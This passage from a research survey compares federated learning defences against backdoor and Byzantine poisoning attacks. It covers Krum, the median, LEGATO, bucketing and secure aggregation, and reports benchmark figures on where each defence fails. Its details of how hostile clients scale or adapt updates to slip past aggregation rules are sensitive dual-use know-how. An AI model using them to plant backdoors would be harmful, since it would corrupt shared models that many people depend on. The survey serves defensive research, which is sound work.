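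Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, tested 13 defences in networks where clients exchange models directly with their neighbours instead of through an aggregator. With 15% of clients malicious, they compared three attacks on IID and non-IID versions of CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The strongest attack's success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 57% on IID data to 74% on non-IID data. The other two attacks' rates rose from 33% to 52% and from 22% to 35%.

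Heterogeneous data most weakened the defences that rely on honest updates being similar. Against Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest together, the strongest attack on traffic signs succeeded 5% of the time with IID data and 84% with heterogeneous data. On CIFAR-10, however, the same attack succeeded at least 68% of the time against every defence, even with IID data. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's classes, which are easier to confuse.

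These figures come from attacks on defended models, while Zawad and colleagues' first experiment had no defence. Heterogeneity can therefore make a backdoor harder to plant in an undefended model but still help the attacker overall by disabling the defence.

A defence that does stop the backdoor may also reject updates from honest clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents FedMAST, which held attack success to about 2% at three levels of heterogeneity but wrongly rejected 24 to 29% of honest updates. The rate was 82 to 93% for the five clients it misjudged most often, whose data naturally resembled signs of an attack. These clients would have contributed almost nothing to the shared model, and an average over all clients would hide this.

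### How honest clients train

Besides their data, honest clients' training settings can affect a backdoor, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) surveyed 15 papers on federated backdoors and found no clear method behind the honest clients' settings. In the published tests of one attack, A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it constant, attack success after the attack ended fell by about 42%, though the model also lost up to 9.7% in ordinary accuracy.

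They then tried four recent attacks with a range of settings, mostly on CIFAR-10. When honest clients made 20 passes through their data in each round instead of two, the attackers' highest success rate fell by 13 to 62 percentage points. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally helped too. With well-chosen settings and no other defence, the A3FL backdoor faded 98.6% sooner once the attack stopped, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

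This is relevant to "Curse or Redemption?", where every client made just one pass over its data per round. That choice may account for some of the high success rates in its tables, and heterogeneity might have a different effect with longer local training, though nobody has yet shown this. Lachnit and Karame kept α at 0.9 and varied only the settings, so their work cannot separate the effect of the settings from that of heterogeneity. Such differences in set-up make federated backdoor studies hard to compare, a problem that the benchmark suite *BackFed* (2025) is meant to solve.

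The two papers also disagree about overfitting. Zawad and colleagues say that honest clients that overfit their own data overwhelm the trigger's effect. Lachnit and Karame argue that an overfitted model is more vulnerable because it can memorise the trigger along with other examples. They may disagree because the first explanation concerns each client's local model and the second concerns the shared one. Lachnit and Karame also give a simpler explanation that fits their results: honest clients that train harder send larger updates, which outweigh the malicious ones in the average.

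## 2021 to 2026: combining updates when some clients are hostile

An aggregator that cannot inspect its clients' data can still change how it combines their updates. One hostile client can distort a plain average, so robust aggregation replaces it with a rule that limits the damage from a minority of bad updates. Researchers call clients that send such updates Byzantine, whether the cause is malice, a faulty machine or a bad connection. The IBM group's rule is LEGATO, which Varma and colleagues published in 2021 without Ludwig. They designed it to handle heterogeneous data, on which the two best-known rules, the coordinate-wise median and Krum, fail.

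### The median and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each weight instead of their mean. Suppose four honest clients return 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one weight, and a hostile client returns 50. The mean is 10.8 and the median is 1.0. If the hostile client sent 5,000 instead, the mean would rise to 1,000.8 and the median would still be 1.0.

Krum compares whole updates. With n clients, of which up to f may be hostile, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score is the sum of two squared distances. Each update of 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, the 1.1 and the 0.9 each score 0.02, and the 50 scores about 4,792, so Krum picks 1.0. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and so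 uses more of the honest clients' work.

Ludwig and colleagues included Krum and the median in IBM's framework, along with Zeno, which ranks updates by how suspicious they look.

Krum and the median both rely on honest updates being similar. Suppose a weight helps the model recognise a class that only one of four honest clients has. That client returns an update of 4 for that weight, and the others return 0. The average is 1, but the median is 0, and Krum also picks a 0. The only client with the class has no effect on this weight, even though nobody has attacked the model, and the same thing can happen in every round.

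Varma and colleagues tested Krum and the median with 25 clients, each holding 1,000 MNIST images. Both rules withstood four hostile clients when every client had a random mix of digits, but they did badly, even without an attack, when each client had images of only one digit.

### How LEGATO works

LEGATO uses every client's update, without identifying which clients are hostile, but gives less weight to the newest updates in the layers of the network where updates fluctuate most. The updates are gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on each client's data. In each round, the aggregator takes five steps.

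1. It adds the new gradients to a log of the most recent rounds, ten in most of the tests.
2. For each layer and each logged round, it divides the size of all the clients' gradients for that layer, taken together, by the sum of the sizes of the clients' whole gradients. Size here means the norm, or length, of the list of numbers.
3. It measures how much this ratio varies from round to round and gives each layer a factor w, which is higher for steadier layers. The factor is the reciprocal of the standard deviation, scaled across the layers.
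4. It replaces each client's gradient for the layer with w times the current gradient plus (1 − w) times the average of that client's earlier ones.
5. It averages the results over all clients and updates the model.

Suppose a client's earlier gradients for one weight average 1 and the client now sends 10. In a steady layer with w = 0.8, the aggregator uses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. In an unstable layer with w = 0.2, it uses 2.8.

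The idea came from a pilot study with ten clients, each holding 1,000 randomly chosen digits. Varma and colleagues trained a small network with and without two hostile clients, which sent random noise with a standard deviation of 200. They compared the first layer's biases (constants that the layer adds to its results) with the weights of a later layer. Without an attack, the two had similar ratios until about round 150, after which the biases' ratio became larger and less steady. With the attack, the ratios diverged earlier and the biases' ratio varied far more, while the later layer's ratio stayed fairly steady. They concluded that attacks most disturb the layers that already vary more.

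Steps 4 and 5 are both averages, so the aggregator would get the same result if it averaged over clients first and then over rounds. In effect, LEGATO smooths the ordinary average over time, by a different amount in each layer. It gives every client equal influence, so it keeps the contributions of clients with rare classes but also those of attackers. Random noise partly cancels out over ten rounds. But if a client sends the same hostile gradient every round, its past average equals its current gradient, so smoothing does not weaken the attack.

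### Where LEGATO wins and loses

The main tests used 25 clients and two kinds of attack. In the first, the Gaussian attack, four hostile clients sent random noise while each client held images of a single digit. LEGATO was more accurate than plain averaging at both noise levels, which had standard deviations of 20 and 100. At 20, it also clearly beat Krum and the median. At 100, it beat Krum but trailed the median until about round 175, and then led only slightly. LEGATO does not reject any updates, so extreme values get through. Varma and colleagues consider this a lesser concern because such an attack is so blatant.

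The length of the log mattered most when the noise was strong. With a log of five rounds, LEGATO behaved much like plain averaging, and with 30 it learned very slowly and sometimes oscillated. In a network with eight convolutional layers instead of two, both methods were less accurate, but LEGATO's lead over plain averaging grew.

The second attack, Fall of Empires, is designed to defeat Krum and the median. Eleven of the 25 clients sent the honest average gradient, reversed and multiplied by 0.001. Each hostile gradient had ten exact copies, which gave it a low score, so Krum chose one of them. LEGATO and plain averaging were both unaffected. With plain averaging, the 14 honest clients still supplied about 56% of the normal step, in the right direction, and the hostile gradients were too small to change it much. The test shows a weakness in Krum but gives little reason to prefer LEGATO to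 plain averaging.

LEGATO's computing time grows in proportion to the number of clients, while Krum's grows with the square of that number. However, LEGATO needs more memory. The pilot study's network had about 1.2 million parameters, so a ten-round log for 25 clients would hold about 300 million numbers. LEGATO also works only for neural networks, because other models have no layers to compare.

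Both attacks aim to lower accuracy, and Varma and colleagues did not test LEGATO against backdoors. Its formula gives some reason to doubt that it would stop them, since an attacker who plants a backdoor usually pushes the model towards the same trigger in every round. Two attacks are also a narrow test. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) give an example in *ByzFL*, a software library for such experiments, where another robust rule did well against one attack and much worse against two others. They therefore recommend judging a rule by its worst result over a set of attacks.

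The 2022 book that Ludwig edited with Baracaldo has two chapters on these problems, neither by Ludwig. Zhou, Baracaldo, Anwar and Varma wrote the chapter on Byzantine threats to neural networks, and Ambrish Rawat, Giulio Zizzo, Muhammad Zaid Hameed and Luis Muñoz-González wrote the chapter on security and robustness.

### Making Krum work with heterogeneous data

Other researchers have kept Krum or the median and made the updates more alike before applying the rule. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020, published at a conference in 2022), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi shuffle the updates, average them in small groups and apply the robust rule to the group averages. If six honest clients return 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, the median is 0. If the aggregator pairs them at random, the two 4s land in different pairs four times out of five. The pair averages are then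 2, 2 and 0, with a median of 2, so the clients with the rare class affect the model. But one hostile update spoils its whole group, so the groups have to be small.

Nearest-neighbour mixing instead replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. Egger and Bitar tested it in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), using MNIST data divided very unevenly between 40 clients, ten of them hostile. When the hostile clients used false labels, mixing raised Krum's accuracy from 62% to 90%. Against the Fall of Empires attack, it raised accuracy from 24% to 52%, which is still poor.

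Krum can also work layer by layer, as LEGATO does, though it still discards updates. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025) compares layerwise versions with the original on non-IID handwritten characters, with no attack. Average accuracy was 89.9% for Krum, 92.3% for layerwise Krum and 93.5% for layerwise Krum with cosine distance instead of ordinary distance. Krum with cosine distance but without separate layers reached 93.6%, so most of the improvement in that test did not depend on treating layers separately.

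Practitioners often preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but nobody had proved that it was robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their robustness coefficient is the squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average, divided by the spread of the honest updates, in the worst case. A lower coefficient means a more robust rule. For 25 clients with four hostile, their formulas put Krum's coefficient between 1.3 and 7.2, and Multi-Krum's between 0.9 and 3.6 when it averages 21 updates. Because these ranges overlap, they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case.

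The guarantee also weakens when honest clients' updates are far apart, because even a rule with a low coefficient may then produce a result far from their average. An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor without moving the model far.

### How the rules fare against backdoors

The benchmark suite *BackFed* tests this directly. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker controlled ten of the 100 clients, and the aggregator chose ten clients per round. The data was moderately heterogeneous (α = 0.5). The repeated attacks lasted 300 rounds, and hostile clients poisoned about a third of each training batch whenever the aggregator chose them. In the one-round attack, all the hostile clients took part at once and scaled up their updates. The table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

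| Rule | Fixed trigger, repeated | Fixed trigger, one round | A3FL, repeated | IBA, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 60 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 83 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric median | 81 | 23 | 99 | 100 |
| Krum | 5 | 76 | 32 | 100 |

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Both did worse than plain averaging against repeated attacks with a fixed trigger, and the ordinary median was no better. The hostile updates differed too little from honest ones for these rules to remove them.

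Krum did much better there but failed against the one-round attack, because the scaled-up updates were close to each other and so scored well. It also failed on FEMNIST when the attacker used rare inputs as triggers. With Krum, 97% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 92% under plain averaging.

The A3FL and IBA attacks adjust the trigger to suit the current model. On CIFAR-10, such triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. They partly exploit weaknesses that an honestly trained model already has, and no rule for combining updates can be expected to remove those weaknesses.

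Some defences that filter out suspicious clients also did badly. FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates in the repeated fixed-trigger attack on CIFAR-10, and the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Multi-Krum reduced the success rate to 12%, but the experimenters gave it the exact number of malicious updates in every round, which a real aggregator would not have. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a version of Krum that estimates this number from the updates.

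Robust rules can also lower accuracy when nobody attacks. In one of the BackFed tests, accuracy was 75% with plain averaging, 68% with Krum and 54% with the median.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, gave their attacker more information. It knows the aggregation rule and every honest update, and it looks for the largest step towards the backdoor that the rule will still accept. Since Krum uses only one update, an attacker whose update is selected controls the whole round. On IID CIFAR-10 data, one hostile client among 20 was enough for a 97% success rate against Krum. Median-of-means, a rule related to the median, resisted one hostile client, but with two the success rate was almost 100%. Few real attackers would see every honest update, though the attack on median-of-means doesn't require it.

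Their defence, Krum⁺, uses Krum during training and then fine-tunes the finished model on a little clean data. Krum rejects updates that differ too much from the others, and fine-tuning removes the weaker backdoors that get past it. With 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set, attack success fell to between 5% and 36% in all eight combinations of trigger and number of hostile clients. Accuracy fell by up to 4 percentage points, and in one case rose by 7. With 500 images the backdoors also failed, but accuracy fell by 10 to 18 points. The defence also held on moderately heterogeneous data. Fenaux and colleagues count any attack success rate below 50% as a successful defence, but a backdoor that works a third of the time could still do harm.

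Krum⁺ is more practical than Zawad and colleagues' clean-data defence because it needs less clean data and retrains only the finished model. Like Krum, though, it lowers the model's accuracy. Against an ordinary sticker-style attack, which Krum blocked, the model was 70% accurate before fine-tuning and 74% after. Plain averaging gave 85% but left the backdoor in place.

### Robust rules and hidden updates

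Krum and the median require access to each client's update, but Ludwig also co-wrote two methods for hiding those updates from the aggregator. He is the fifth author of both papers, which appeared at the same ACM workshop in 2019. *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, first posted online in 2018, combines encryption with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can infer about a single record. The aggregator can add the encrypted updates together, but only a set number of clients acting jointly can decrypt the total.

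This takes several message exchanges per round. *HybridAlpha* (2019) needs only one, because it uses functional encryption, in which a special key reveals only the combined result. It cut training time by 68% and data transfer by 92% on average compared with earlier cryptographic methods.

Ludwig and colleagues list robust aggregation and secure aggregation as options in IBM's framework, but a federation can't simply switch on both. Krum measures the distances between updates and the median sorts their values, so both methods need the individual updates, while secure aggregation reveals only the total.

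One option is a rule that needs only totals. *LiBRA* (2026) gives the geometric median as an example, since an aggregator can compute it as a series of secure averages. But that rule made repeated fixed-trigger attacks more successful in the BackFed tests. LEGATO might also need only totals, because it averages over all clients and its layer factors could be computed from totals of the clients' gradient sizes. Hostile clients could misreport those sizes, though, and Varma and colleagues assumed an aggregator that logs every gradient. LiBRA's own method chooses clients without reading their model weights, but the clients still have to upload those weights for aggregation.

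Egger and Bitar keep Krum and hide the updates it compares. Each client splits its update into coded shares and sends one to every other client. A small group of clients cannot reconstruct an update from the shares it holds, but all the clients together can use their shares to calculate the distances between updates. The aggregator learns these distances, uses them for nearest-neighbour mixing and Krum, and recovers only the final result. Because of the mixing, that result combines many clients' updates, whereas ordinary Krum would expose the single update it selected.

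With 40 clients and ten hostile ones, the protocol protects privacy against groups of up to nine colluding clients. It assumes that no client colludes with the aggregator. The distances may also reveal information, such as which hospitals have similar patients.

The amount of data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients, whereas it grew in direct proportion in an earlier protocol that used Multi-Krum without mixing. To reduce this, Egger and Bitar had clients send a few numbers describing how small random changes to the model affected its error. When they fine-tuned a language model with 355 million parameters, each client shared only five such numbers per round instead of a full gradient. The model reached an accuracy comparable to that of the best existing methods, even though three of the 15 clients were hostile. All the attacks they tried aimed to lower accuracy,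 so it is unclear how well the protocol would stop a backdoor.
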